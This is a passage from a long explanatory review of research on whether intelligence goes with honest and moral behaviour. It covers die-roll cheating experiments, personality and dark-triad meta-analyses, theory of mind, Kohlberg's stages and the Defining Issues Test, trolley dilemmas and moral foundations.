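| CRT: 2 correct | 40 | 17% | 35% |
| CRT: 3 correct | 26 | 8% | 54% |
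| Expected if everyone is honest | | 17% | 50% |

Of the 40 people with the lowest Raven's scores, 19 reported rolling a six, when chance would produce about seven. About 12 of those reports were probably false, though nobody can tell which ones.

Both tests predicted the reports, which were 0.28 points lower for each extra correct answer on Raven's and 0.29 points lower for each extra correct answer on the CRT. When Ruffle and Tobol controlled for a long list of other characteristics, the CRT result became statistically uncertain (p = 0.064), while the Raven's result barely changed. The evidence is therefore stronger for ability than for reflection, but 156 people are too few to separate two such closely related measures with much confidence.

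These results count against the idea that less able people cheat only because they have more to gain. Income did not explain the link between ability and cheating either. Greater need may still strengthen this link at school, where less able students have more to gain from cheating.

### Being honest and looking honest

The more able participants may have been more honest, or they may have been more careful to look honest. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that these participants thought harder about the consequences of lying. Some may have suspected a hidden camera, but Ruffle and Tobol find it more plausible that they realised reporting a false six would make them think of themselves as cheats. They also suggest that able people may be quicker to recognise the die roll as a test of honesty and to follow the social norm. The experiment does not distinguish between fear of a camera, which is a selfish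 reason not to lie, and reluctance to be a cheat, which is much closer to a moral one.

Of the 206 soldiers with high entrance scores, 25 reported a six, fewer than the 34 or so expected by chance. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and may be luck. If it is real, some soldiers who rolled a six gave up free time by reporting a lower number, perhaps because their comrades would notice them leaving three hours early. Reporting a four after rolling a six is also a lie, but under this method it makes the group look more honest.

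Concern about reputation explains the civilians' behaviour less well, because they took cash from strangers and had no officer or comrades to impress. They might still have suspected a trap. So might Hartshorne and May's brighter pupils, who could well have wondered why an adult would hand out an answer key and then pay no attention.

The die-roll task also makes the benefit of lying obvious to everyone, because the experimenter explains the reward for each number. In other situations, people have to notice that they could cheat. Ruffle and Tobol describe a 2013 experiment by Toke Fosgaard and colleagues on how cheating depends on being aware that it is possible and believing that others do it. People with higher CRT scores were more likely to cheat in that experiment. Ruffle and Tobol accept that their result might reverse when the drawbacks of lying are obvious and the gains are hidden.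 Many frauds fit this description, since everyone knows that fraud can lead to prison but few people would spot the weakness in a company's accounts.

### Whether ability helps people lie well

Lying about a die roll takes no skill, because nobody questions the answer. Outside the laboratory, a liar often has to invent a believable story, remember it and guess what the listener already knows. Intelligence should help with all of this, just as it may help violent offenders handle an interrogation.

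Job applications offer one way to study skilled lying. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate on personality questionnaires, and more able applicants may find it easier to work out which answers an employer wants. But in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations*, Schilling, Becker and colleagues describe earlier research on ability and applicants' scores as inconclusive. A high score also doesn't prove that an applicant lied, because they may really be as organised and calm as their answers suggest. To measure skill at lying, researchers would need to know the truth about each person and test whether a suspicious listener could detect their lies.

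More intelligent people might lie less often but more convincingly. If so, measures that rely on catching liars would exaggerate how honest intelligent people are, but the die-roll method would not.

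## Studies of empathy, social understanding and personality

The studies of crime, giving, games and cheating measured conduct, and most could not separate concern for others from caution, good organisation or the hope of getting something back. Psychologists also try to measure motives more directly, with questionnaires about personality and feelings. If intelligent people behave better because they care more about others, their answers should show it. According to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, the early twentieth-century American psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that virtues and social skills probably rise with cognitive ability, much as scores on different mental tests rise together.

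### Agreeableness and compassion

Most personality researchers describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative feelings). Agreeableness, which covers compassion, trust and politeness, is the closest of the five to a moral motive. *Similar Personality Patterns Are Associated with Empathy in Four Different Countries* reports that agreeableness correlated at 0.47 with a general measure of empathy and at 0.35 with concern for people in trouble, more strongly than any of the other four traits. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences*, a review of 142 meta-analyses, found that agreeableness had effects in a desirable direction on 93% of 275 variables, though the average correlation was only 0.16.

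Intelligence and agreeableness appear to be unrelated. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled 179 samples with 104,048 people and found an average correlation of 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Women score higher than men on agreeableness and, in these samples, slightly lower on intelligence tests, which could hide a positive link, but controlling for sex raised the correlation by only about 0.02.

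An average of zero could also hide opposite links with narrower traits, so Anglim and colleagues examined those separately for several questionnaires.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Correlation with general intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory–2 | 0.01 | 1,477 |
| Altruism | NEO Personality Inventory | −0.07 | 28,635 |
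| Tender-mindedness | NEO Personality Inventory | −0.05 | 28,635 |
| Trust | NEO Personality Inventory | 0.04 | 28,635 |
| Honesty–humility | HEXACO | 0.02 | 32,165 |
| Fairness | HEXACO | 0.01 | 29,846 |
| Greed avoidance | HEXACO | 0.06 | 29,846 |

The HEXACO questionnaire adds a sixth trait, honesty–humility, to a revised version of the Big Five. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and people who score low on it tend to exploit others. None of the correlations in the table is larger than 0.10, and those for compassion, altruism and tender-mindedness differ in sign, although these traits sound the most alike.

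Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, found a much stronger link between compassion and general mental ability, with a correlation of 0.26 based on 357,568 people. Politeness, the other half of agreeableness, correlated negatively with several abilities, including the ability to infer rules from examples (−0.12). Stanek and Ones suggest that compassion builds goodwill that a person can later draw on, while intelligent people may have less need of the social protection that politeness offers. If compassion and politeness are related to intelligence in opposite directions, this could explain why agreeableness as a whole shows no link.

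The 0.26 correlation is based on 357,568 people, but it is less secure than that number implies because they come from only 17 samples. For compassion and creativity, Stanek and Ones had 360,973 people in four samples, so one large survey must supply most of the data. It is probably Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high school students and by far the largest study in their database. If one survey contributed 350,000 of the 357,568 people, the other 16 samples together would carry about 2% of the weight. In an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones report that most of their results changed little without this survey, but those that did change tended to weaken. They also corrected the 0.26 for measurement error, whereas the correlations in the table are uncorrected. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the uncorrected figure would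 be about 0.22, still far above the 0.01 and 0.10 that Anglim and colleagues found.

A small positive link between intelligence and compassion is therefore possible, but the evidence does not establish one. All these studies also rely on self-reports. Callous people may sincerely believe they are kind, and intelligent people may be better at guessing which answers look good.

### Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism

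Some researchers have expected the opposite of Thorndike's virtuous intelligence, that people who exploit others might be unusually clever, since elaborate deceptions require planning. Psychologists call three exploitative traits the dark triad. Psychopathy combines superficial charm, deceit and a lack of remorse with impulsive and often criminal behaviour. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people and a lack of firm moral standards. Narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate.

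*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found almost no connection between intelligence and Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. The correlation was 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and neither differed significantly from zero, though each figure is based on fewer than 3,000 people. For psychopathy, with 34,253 people, the correlation was −0.08. A person with an IQ of 130 would be expected to score about 0.15 SD below average on psychopathy, a difference too small to notice in an individual.

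The meta-analysis also compared verbal with non-verbal ability, in case manipulators were especially good at talking or at abstract planning, and found no meaningful difference. Narcissists tend to overestimate their own intelligence. The meta-analysis found no convincing evidence that people with dark traits are especially successful at manipulating others, so there may be no need to explain how they could manage it without being more intelligent.

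The small negative link between intelligence and psychopathy comes mainly from one part of the trait. Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained assessor scores out of 40. People who scored higher on Factor 2, which covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and a history of crime, tended to have lower intelligence. The interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulation, were unrelated to intelligence. Since convictions raise the checklist score, some of the link with Factor 2 may reflect the association between IQ and crime. The link is therefore weak evidence that intelligent people have better motives.

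One result in the same meta-analysis points to a stronger relationship. Seven research groups supplied raw data on 966 people, mostly offenders, and the correlation in the combined data was −0.32, although most of the separate datasets showed about −0.10. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* suggests that each dataset covered too narrow a range of people, which would lower the correlations within it. But combining the data could also have created part of the link. If two equally large samples differ by one SD in average IQ and one SD in average psychopathy, in opposite directions, the combined data will show a correlation of −0.20 even if the traits are unrelated within each sample. Such differences could easily arise if one sample came from a secure hospital and another from an ordinary prison. The meta-analysis gives more weight to its main result.

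A separate meta-analysis of 97 studies of men found a similar result. Men with psychopathy scored 0.12 SD lower on intelligence tests than comparison groups, or about 2 IQ points. The gap was 0.40 SD, or 6 points, for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on repeated lawbreaking, deceit and aggression. Most of the psychopathic men were prisoners compared with other prisoners. Many studies also matched the groups on IQ, which would hide part of any difference.

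Even if intelligence is uncorrelated with callousness, it could still affect what callous people do. An intelligent person with no concern for others might avoid crime because the risks usually outweigh the gains, or might commit it more effectively. Muñoz and colleagues (2008) found that higher intelligence was associated with more violent offending among people with psychopathic traits, but Salekin and colleagues (2010) found no relationship between IQ and offending in such a group.

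### Understanding other people's minds

People need social understanding as well as good motives to treat others well. A kind man may hurt a grieving friend with a joke because he hasn't noticed her grief. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, including when their beliefs differ from one's own. In the best-known test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the box, where the marble is. By about five, most children choose the basket, because they understand that the doll has a false belief.

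Children who understand other minds better also tend to help and share more. Across 24 studies of 16,265 children and teenagers, theory of mind correlated with prosocial behaviour at 0.24. The same researchers pooled 29 studies of empathy and found a stronger correlation, 0.36. Sharing another person's feelings may therefore matter more for helping than knowing what they think, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

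Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others. Some researchers measure it by asking people to rate their own ability, which has the same weakness as asking them how intelligent they are. Others use tests with right and wrong answers, such as showing a face or playing a voice and asking which emotion it expresses. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Emotion Recognition Ability and Intelligence*, Schlegel, Palese and colleagues (2020) pooled 133 samples and found that more intelligent people did slightly better on such tests, with an average correlation of 0.19.

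This advantage in social understanding is too small to explain much of the difference in helping. If intelligence improved social understanding enough to account for their entire correlation (0.19), and social understanding made people more helpful enough to account for that entire correlation (0.24), the resulting correlation between intelligence and helping would be about 0.05 (0.19 × 0.24). This calculation treats recognising emotions and theory of mind as the same ability, although they are different. In the Swedish registers, the correlation between ability and donating was about 0.19.

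### How social understanding helps people manipulate others

Understanding what other people think and feel is also useful for harming them. Fraudsters, for example, have to know what their victims hope for, and blackmailers have to know what theirs fear.

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with three-year-olds who had not managed to deceive an opponent in a hiding game. Some children received training about beliefs and other mental states, and the rest about physical objects. Those trained about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Because the researchers assigned the training, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. Lying in a game is harmless and a normal part of growing up, but the children's earlier honesty had evidently depended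 on not knowing how to deceive.

Emotional skill seems to help adults act on the motives they already have, good or bad. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) tested people's knowledge of how to manage emotions and measured their moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to their view of themselves. People with a strong moral identity behaved more prosocially in an economic game, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. In a second study, the link between Machiavellianism and mistreating others at work was also stronger among people with more of this knowledge.

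Ability may still make deliberate manipulation slightly less attractive. In Stanek and Ones's data, people who scored higher on several tests of reasoning and knowledge described themselves as a little less manipulative, with correlations of about 0.11 to 0.13. The exception was the ability to produce many ideas quickly, which was associated with higher self-reported manipulativeness (a correlation of 0.15, from only 1,157 people).

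### Empathy and moral identity as explanations for helping

If intelligence makes people more helpful, it might do so by increasing empathy or strengthening moral identity. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, examined this in the 518 Chinese undergraduates mentioned earlier in connection with charity. The students took Raven's matrices and answered questionnaires about how often they helped others, how much they felt for people in trouble, how readily they took other people's point of view, and how important being moral was to them. The more intelligent students reported more empathy and a stronger moral identity, and these differences could statistically account for the link between intelligence and helping. The pattern was the same for men and women.

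PsyPost's *Mindfulness might hinder prosocial behavior among individuals with high intelligence* (2023) describes a later study of 759 Chinese students by Guo's group. More intelligent students again tended to report more helping and to be more empathetic.

Guo and colleagues used mediation analysis. In this method, researchers first estimate how much empathy rises with intelligence. They then estimate how much helping rises with empathy among people of the same intelligence. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between intelligence and helping that empathy supposedly explains.

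The calculation assumes the causal order it is meant to support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence correlates at 0.2 with both empathy and helping, and that empathy and helping correlate at 0.5. The second step of the calculation gives (0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.48. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an indirect effect of about 0.096, so empathy appears to explain 48% of the link between intelligence and helping. But a researcher who believed that helping people makes a person more empathetic could swap the two variables, and helping would then appear to explain 48% of the link between intelligence and empathy, so the correlations don't favour either order.

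Measuring everything at the same time makes this problem hard to solve. If researchers had measured empathy years before the helping, they could at least rule out that the helping caused the empathy. Self-reports are also a problem, because students who like to think well of themselves will probably claim more empathy, a stronger moral identity and more good deeds, so these answers will correlate even if none of them is accurate.

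Tyshko reports another possible explanation for the findings, that intelligent people recognise the long-term benefits of helping others. This would be much closer to the strategic cooperation in repeated games than to moral concern. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that raised empathy in some people and then measured how much they helped when nobody could repay them.

### Whether psychopathic offenders can tell right from wrong

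Most of these studies measure how much people care about others or how well they understand them, so they don't show whether uncaring people also fail to recognise which acts are wrong. Psychopathic offenders are the obvious group to study here because they can usually reason about as well as other offenders, but show little remorse or empathy and return to crime after prison at much higher rates.

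An early test used the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Most people think hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking in class is wrong only if a rule forbids it. In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to make this distinction and tended to say that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong even with permission. They may not have grasped the difference, or they may have condemned everything because they were in a secure hospital and wanted to seem reformed.

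In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were ones people consider wrong even without a rule against them. They asked the prisoners to pick out those acts, so that condemning everything would not help. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, but those with higher IQs sorted the acts more accurately. Intelligence therefore seems to help people identify what others consider morally wrong, though all of these prisoners had been convicted of crimes.

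In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people without a criminal record, asking whether it would be permissible to harm one person to save several. All three groups judged such harm less acceptable when it required physical contact with the victim, and the psychopathic offenders' answers followed the same pattern as those of the other groups. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about the difference.

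The title claims more than the experiment can show. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them. Many of the dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so giving the same answers as other people doesn't show that someone knows the right ones. Aharoni and colleagues concluded more cautiously that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

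A prisoner may also know what society condemns without sharing the judgement, much as an atheist can say which acts a religion forbids. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person makes genuine moral judgements, which matters to the debate over whether moral judgement is motivating in itself. For predicting conduct, it matters more that people can identify wrongs accurately and still commit them. Knowing what is wrong and caring about it may still be partly related, since Aharoni and colleagues found that some components of psychopathy predicted worse performance, even though the total score did not.

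## Tests of moral judgement and moral values

Recognising acts that most people condemn takes little reasoning, and psychopathic offenders can usually do it. Psychologists who study moral development ask harder questions, in which moral claims conflict, and examine the reasons people give for their answers. Intelligence should help more with these questions than with telling theft from rudeness.

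### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife. The chemist charges ten times what the drug costs to make, and refuses to let Heinz pay half now and the rest later. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug. He assigned people to a stage of moral development based on their reasons and ignored their choice, so two people who disagreed about the theft could be at the same stage.

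| Level | Stage | Typical reason in the Heinz dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Heinz would go to prison |
| Preconventional | 2 | Heinz needs his wife, so stealing is worth the risk |
| Conventional | 3 | A good husband would try to save her |
| Conventional | 4 | Society would break down if people stole whenever they had a reason |
| Postconventional | 5 | Her right to live outweighs the chemist's right to his property |
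| Postconventional | 6 | Every life has equal worth, so Heinz should do the same for a stranger |

Kohlberg drew on the work of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who held that children's logical thinking develops in a fixed order. Kohlberg thought that everyone moves through the moral stages in order, without skipping any, and that each stage requires mental operations that the previous one did not. If so, more intelligent children should progress faster.

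Few people in Kohlberg's research reached the top stages of moral judgement. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, call this one of the most serious problems with his work, because he defined the whole sequence from the perspective of the highest stages. They think the interview is part of the reason, since people have to construct an argument from scratch. That can be harder than recognising one, just as someone who can't recall their telephone number from ten years ago may still be able to pick it from a list of five.

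### The Defining Issues Test

The American psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s as a multiple-choice alternative to the interview. The original version has six dilemmas, each followed by twelve considerations that might affect the decision. The test-taker rates the importance of each consideration and then ranks the top four, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The usual score, called the P score, is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional considerations. If someone ranked postconventional considerations first and third in every dilemma, and other kinds second and fourth, the P score would be 60. A few considerations sound lofty but mean nothing, which helps researchers identify people who choose whatever sounds impressive.

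Kohlberg doubted that ratings could reveal how people think, and joked that the DIT reminded him of alchemy. Rest and colleagues replied that people often can't explain how they reach a judgement, so interviews may not reveal it either. They observed that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, and those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists.

Both methods also rely on a moral theory. Rest and colleagues accept this and say that postconventional thinking is philosophically better than conventional thinking. Some critics see the scale as political ideology presented as mental development. In 1983, the British psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked moderate and right-wing students to take the DIT as a left-wing radical would, and their scores rose. The students could evidently recognise postconventional arguments but did not normally think them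 the most important. A low score may therefore reflect a different moral outlook as well as less developed reasoning.

### Whether the test measures more than verbal ability

Rest reported that DIT scores mostly correlate at 0.2 to 0.5 with measures of intelligence and school achievement. A correlation of 0.2 is about as strong as the links between intelligence and crime or charitable giving, and 0.5 is much stronger. But the American psychologist David Lykken suggested that people with a larger vocabulary may simply find the test's abstract statements easier to understand. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) tested this in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*

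Sanders and colleagues ran two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a measure of moral reasoning, than their average-ability peers and college freshmen four to five years older. Sanders and colleagues compared verbal ability with several other psychological measures and concluded that verbal ability explained the advantage. They found no support for the idea that the DIT measures something distinct from verbal ability, and advised including a verbal test in any study of moral reasoning.

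Education also matters. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, cite estimates that formal education and social maturity together explain 30% to 50% of the variance in DIT scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.71. A bright student who spends years at university may score well because of what the lecturers taught.

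Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, judge the validity of the DIT by six criteria. Scores should rise with age and education, rise in the same people over time, and respond to teaching. They should also correlate with understanding of moral arguments, with prosocial behaviour and with support for civil liberties. A vocabulary test would probably meet several of these criteria, since vocabulary also grows with age and schooling. A correlation with prosocial behaviour does not settle whether the DIT measures more than intelligence, because intelligence also predicts charitable giving.

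Stephen Thoma and colleagues answered this objection in 1999 by controlling for verbal ability, and reported that DIT scores were still related to people's moral views. The dispute remains open, however. In *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*, Pitt Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007) note that studies disagree about how the test relates to intelligence, and call for research that covers more aspects of intellect. The safest conclusion is that DIT scores partly measure verbal ability, so their correlation with an IQ test that has many verbal questions overstates how much intelligence improves moral judgement.

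### Gifted children and the faults of the research

Most research on intelligence and moral development compares gifted children with others. Tourreix and colleagues found 21 studies on the subject, and most reported higher scores among the gifted. In one, the gap was 1.07 SD, which would put the average gifted adolescent above about 86% of the comparison group. In another, the differences ranged from −0.11 to 0.50 SD. Several studies found that high ability did not reliably predict more advanced moral development.

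Fair and Fasko argue that many of these comparisons are weak evidence about intelligence, because researchers equated it with giftedness and often did not explain how children qualified as gifted. Schools may class children as gifted because of good marks, musical talent or a teacher's recommendation. In a Spanish study, 21 supposedly gifted children showed more ethical sensitivity than 23 others, but a "professional" had judged their ability without a standardised intelligence test. Fair and Fasko note that the study did not specify the kind of professional.

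The children were also unrepresentative in other ways. One study that Fair and Fasko describe recruited 100 middle-class pupils from a single Jewish parochial school, and another used pupils from a private preparatory school and a suburban state school. Families that choose and pay for a particular school may also talk more about right and wrong at home, which would raise the children's moral scores regardless of intelligence. The measures in some early work are also unclear. Albert Wiggam wrote in 1941 that people become more moral as they become more intelligent, but he did not name the tests of honesty and self-control he cited or report their reliability.

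Age may matter as much as ability. In an early study with reliable measures, highly intelligent children did better than average children on two of four parts of a moral judgement interview. But older children of average intelligence did better on those two parts than younger children of high intelligence, who had had less time to learn how people treat each other.

Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, avoided several of these faults. They gave 129 German children aged six to eight a non-verbal intelligence test and told them four picture stories about children who stole sweets, hid someone's property, picked on another child or refused to share. The children said whether each act was okay, how they would feel if they had done it, and why. They scored 2 if they expected to feel bad for a moral reason, such as the victim's sadness; 1 if they expected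 to feel bad for another reason, such as getting into trouble; and 0 if they expected to feel good for a non-moral reason.

Beißert and Hasselhorn found no significant correlation between intelligence and moral development in any of the stories. They suggest that the usual tests set one moral principle against another, whereas children mostly face conflicts between a duty and something they want. Intelligence may help more with a verbal puzzle like the Heinz dilemma than with a story about stolen sweets.

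The study could have missed a weak link, though. With 129 children, a study would find a statistically significant link about nine times in ten if the true correlation were 0.3, but only about three times in five if it were 0.2. Fair and Fasko also criticise Beißert and Hasselhorn for interviewing some children at home and others at school, and for measuring only one component of intelligence. The result is still evidence against a strong link at this age.

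### From moral judgement to action

In Rest's own model, which Fair and Fasko describe, moral judgement is only one of four components of moral conduct. People also have to notice that a situation raises a moral question, care enough about doing right, and have the strength of character to do it. A manager may score highly on the DIT but never notice that a bonus scheme encourages staff to mislead customers.

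In 1980, the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed more than 70 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their behaviour. About three quarters of them found a positive relationship. The evidence was clearest for delinquents, who reasoned at lower stages than other young people, and weaker for honesty and altruism. Blasi found that people at higher stages were better at resisting pressure to change their moral judgements, but found little evidence that postconventional reasoners were better at resisting pressure to act against their judgements.

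Geert Jan Stams and colleagues (2006) pooled 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents scored 0.76 SD lower in moral judgement than their peers. This gap is about as large as the difference in cognitive ability between Swedish men with and without a violent conviction. The gap in moral judgement remained after Stams and colleagues controlled for intelligence, age, sex and social class, so differences in IQ probably don't fully explain it.

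But the direction of cause is uncertain. The gap was especially large among delinquents in custody, and life in an institution may encourage people to think in terms of punishment and favours. If poor moral judgement were a major cause of crime, it should also predict which offenders reoffend. Eveline van Vugt and colleagues (2011) examined this in 19 studies of nearly 16,000 offenders. Those with more mature moral development reoffended less, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. Offenders differ less from each other than from the general population, which lowers the correlation, but scores on these tests are still a poor guide to whether a particular offender will reoffend.

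### Sacrificial dilemmas

Since about 2000, many researchers have turned from Kohlberg's dilemmas to ones in which a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In a harder version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it.

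Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best outcome, so they would normally sacrifice one person to save five. Deontologists hold that duties and rights can forbid an act even when it would lead to a better outcome. The American psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that consequentialist answers to such dilemmas usually come from slow, deliberate reasoning and deontological ones from a quick emotional reaction. If he is right, people who are better at reasoning might give more consequentialist answers.

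Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested whether cognitive ability predicts a preference for consequentialist or deontological answers. In two studies, 421 Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could. In a third, 254 North Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test online. Across all 675 people, ability predicted neither preference, with correlations of −0.02 for consequentialist answers and 0.04 for deontological ones.

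Failing to find a correlation does not show that there is none, so Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether no link or the positive link they had expected better explained the data. They concluded that no link was 7.2 times more credible. This ratio depends on prior assumptions about the likely size of a link, and it ranged from 2.7 to almost 200 under the other assumptions they tried, always favouring no link. Most participants were university students, though, and their narrow range of ability would weaken any correlation.

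### The Cognitive Reflection Test and consequentialist answers

Joseph Paxton and colleagues (2012) had earlier found that people who scored higher on the CRT, the test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, gave more consequentialist answers. The correlation was 0.39, but the study had only 41 participants. Bostyn and colleagues list three later results, from samples of 246 to 316 people, with correlations of 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08. The average of all four correlations, weighted by sample size, is about 0.09.

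Bostyn and colleagues suggest that any such link comes from the motivation to think rather than the ability. People who like to deliberate may take longer to answer, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The difference between 0.09 and −0.02 is small, the results vary from sample to sample, and they did not measure motivation in their own studies.

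Standard dilemmas also have a flaw that could hide a link or create a false one. They force people to choose between a consequentialist and a deontological answer, so anyone who is less opposed to harm looks more consequentialist. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski dealt with this by adding dilemmas in which the harm, such as torturing someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop, does so little good that consequentialists should reject it as well as deontologists.

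Their method, process dissociation, produces two separate scores. The consequentialist score, U, is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is small, minus the share they reject when the benefit is large. The deontological score, D, is the share they reject when the benefit is large, divided by 1 − U. The table shows two invented people who answered ten dilemmas of each kind.

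| | Rejects harm with a small benefit | Rejects harm with a large benefit | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Anna and Ben both accept the sacrifice in eight of the ten standard dilemmas, so they would be rated equally consequentialist in an ordinary study. But Anna dislikes harming people and accepts harm only when it saves others, whereas Ben accepts most harm regardless of what it achieves.

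Nick Byrd and Paul Conway (2019) used this method to compare two kinds of reflection. People who did well on the CRT and similar arithmetic problems had higher consequentialist scores, but their deontological scores were no different from other people's. People who did well on logic problems scored higher on both. In a typical logic problem, the premises are that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and the test-taker must decide whether it follows that roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, so the test-taker has to set aside what they already believe.

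These results suggest that careful thinking can strengthen either kind of moral consideration. The CRT may be linked only to consequentialist answers because its questions involve numbers, and people who are comfortable with numbers may give more weight to how many lives are at stake. Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2015) had already questioned whether the ability to override an intuition explains the CRT's link to these answers. They found that arithmetic problems without a tempting wrong answer predicted moral judgements about as well. Skill at calculation can't be the whole explanation, because everyone knows that five is more than one. As Bostyn and colleagues point out, the hard part is deciding whether the benefit justifies breaking a moral rule.

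Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2021) reached a conclusion closer to Greene's. Across eight studies, people who reasoned better and tended to think more deliberately had higher consequentialist scores, but were no more or less concerned about causing harm. This result conflicts with that of Bostyn and colleagues, who found no link with ability even in the one study where they used process dissociation. It also differs from the finding that logical reflection strengthens deontological tendencies. The link between reasoning and consequentialist answers is probably real but weak, and it depends on which kind of reasoning researchers test.

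### Why a consequentialist answer is not necessarily a better one

Some researchers take the link between reflection and consequentialist judgements as evidence that these judgements are more rational. But a deontologist could equally conclude that reflective people are better at talking themselves out of a sound objection to killing.

People also give the same answer for different reasons, as Anna and Ben do. Bostyn and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more empathic concern gave more deontological answers, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.30. One explanation is that such people are more averse to the harmful act itself, rather than more concerned about its victim. These correlations mean that a group of people who approve of sacrifices will include some who think hard about the greater good and others who are less troubled by hurting someone.

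Approving of a sacrifice is also only a small part of consequentialism, which requires people to give as much weight to a stranger's welfare as to their own. Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) found that people who approved of sacrifices in these dilemmas were not generally more willing to make sacrifices themselves for distant strangers. Respondents give up nothing by saying that an imaginary man should die to save five others, while someone who gives a tenth of their salary to prevent malaria acts on the same principle at their own expense.

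### Moral foundations

Dilemmas of this kind concern harm and rights, but people also moralise about disloyalty, disrespect and impurity. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares moral intuitions to taste buds and, as Fair and Fasko explain, first proposed five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He argues that each evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced. Sanctity, for example, may have developed from the need to avoid parasites and disease. Haidt later added liberty. Researchers measure these foundations with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements about, say, respecting authority or protecting the weak.

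Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2025) compared such answers with cognitive ability in two studies of 1,320 people in total. People with higher ability endorsed the moral foundations in general less strongly. This differs from the pattern among political liberals, who tend to care less about authority and sanctity but more about care and fairness.

The result could mean that intelligent people are less moral, but there are at least two other explanations. If moral foundations are intuitions, people who reason more may be more willing to question them. Someone who considers that members of criminal gangs can be loyal may agree less strongly that loyalty matters, yet be just as loyal to their friends. The other explanation is that people differ in how they fill in questionnaires. Those with less education tend to agree with statements more readily, regardless of content. More able people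 may also look for exceptions and avoid the ends of the scale, and either habit would lower their scores on every foundation.

The personality questionnaires, donation registers and private die rolls all count against the idea that intelligent people care less about others. Weaker agreement with moral statements is therefore poor evidence that someone behaves worse, and a high DIT score is also poor evidence that they behave well.

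Researchers also dispute whether the foundations are separate. Fair and Fasko recommend reading Haidt alongside the psychologist Kurt Gray, who argues that every moral disagreement stems from differences in what people perceive as harmful. On Gray's view, someone who rejects a statement about sanctity may do so because they see no victim. Intelligent people might then care about harm as much as others do but differ in their beliefs about what causes it.

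### Prejudice

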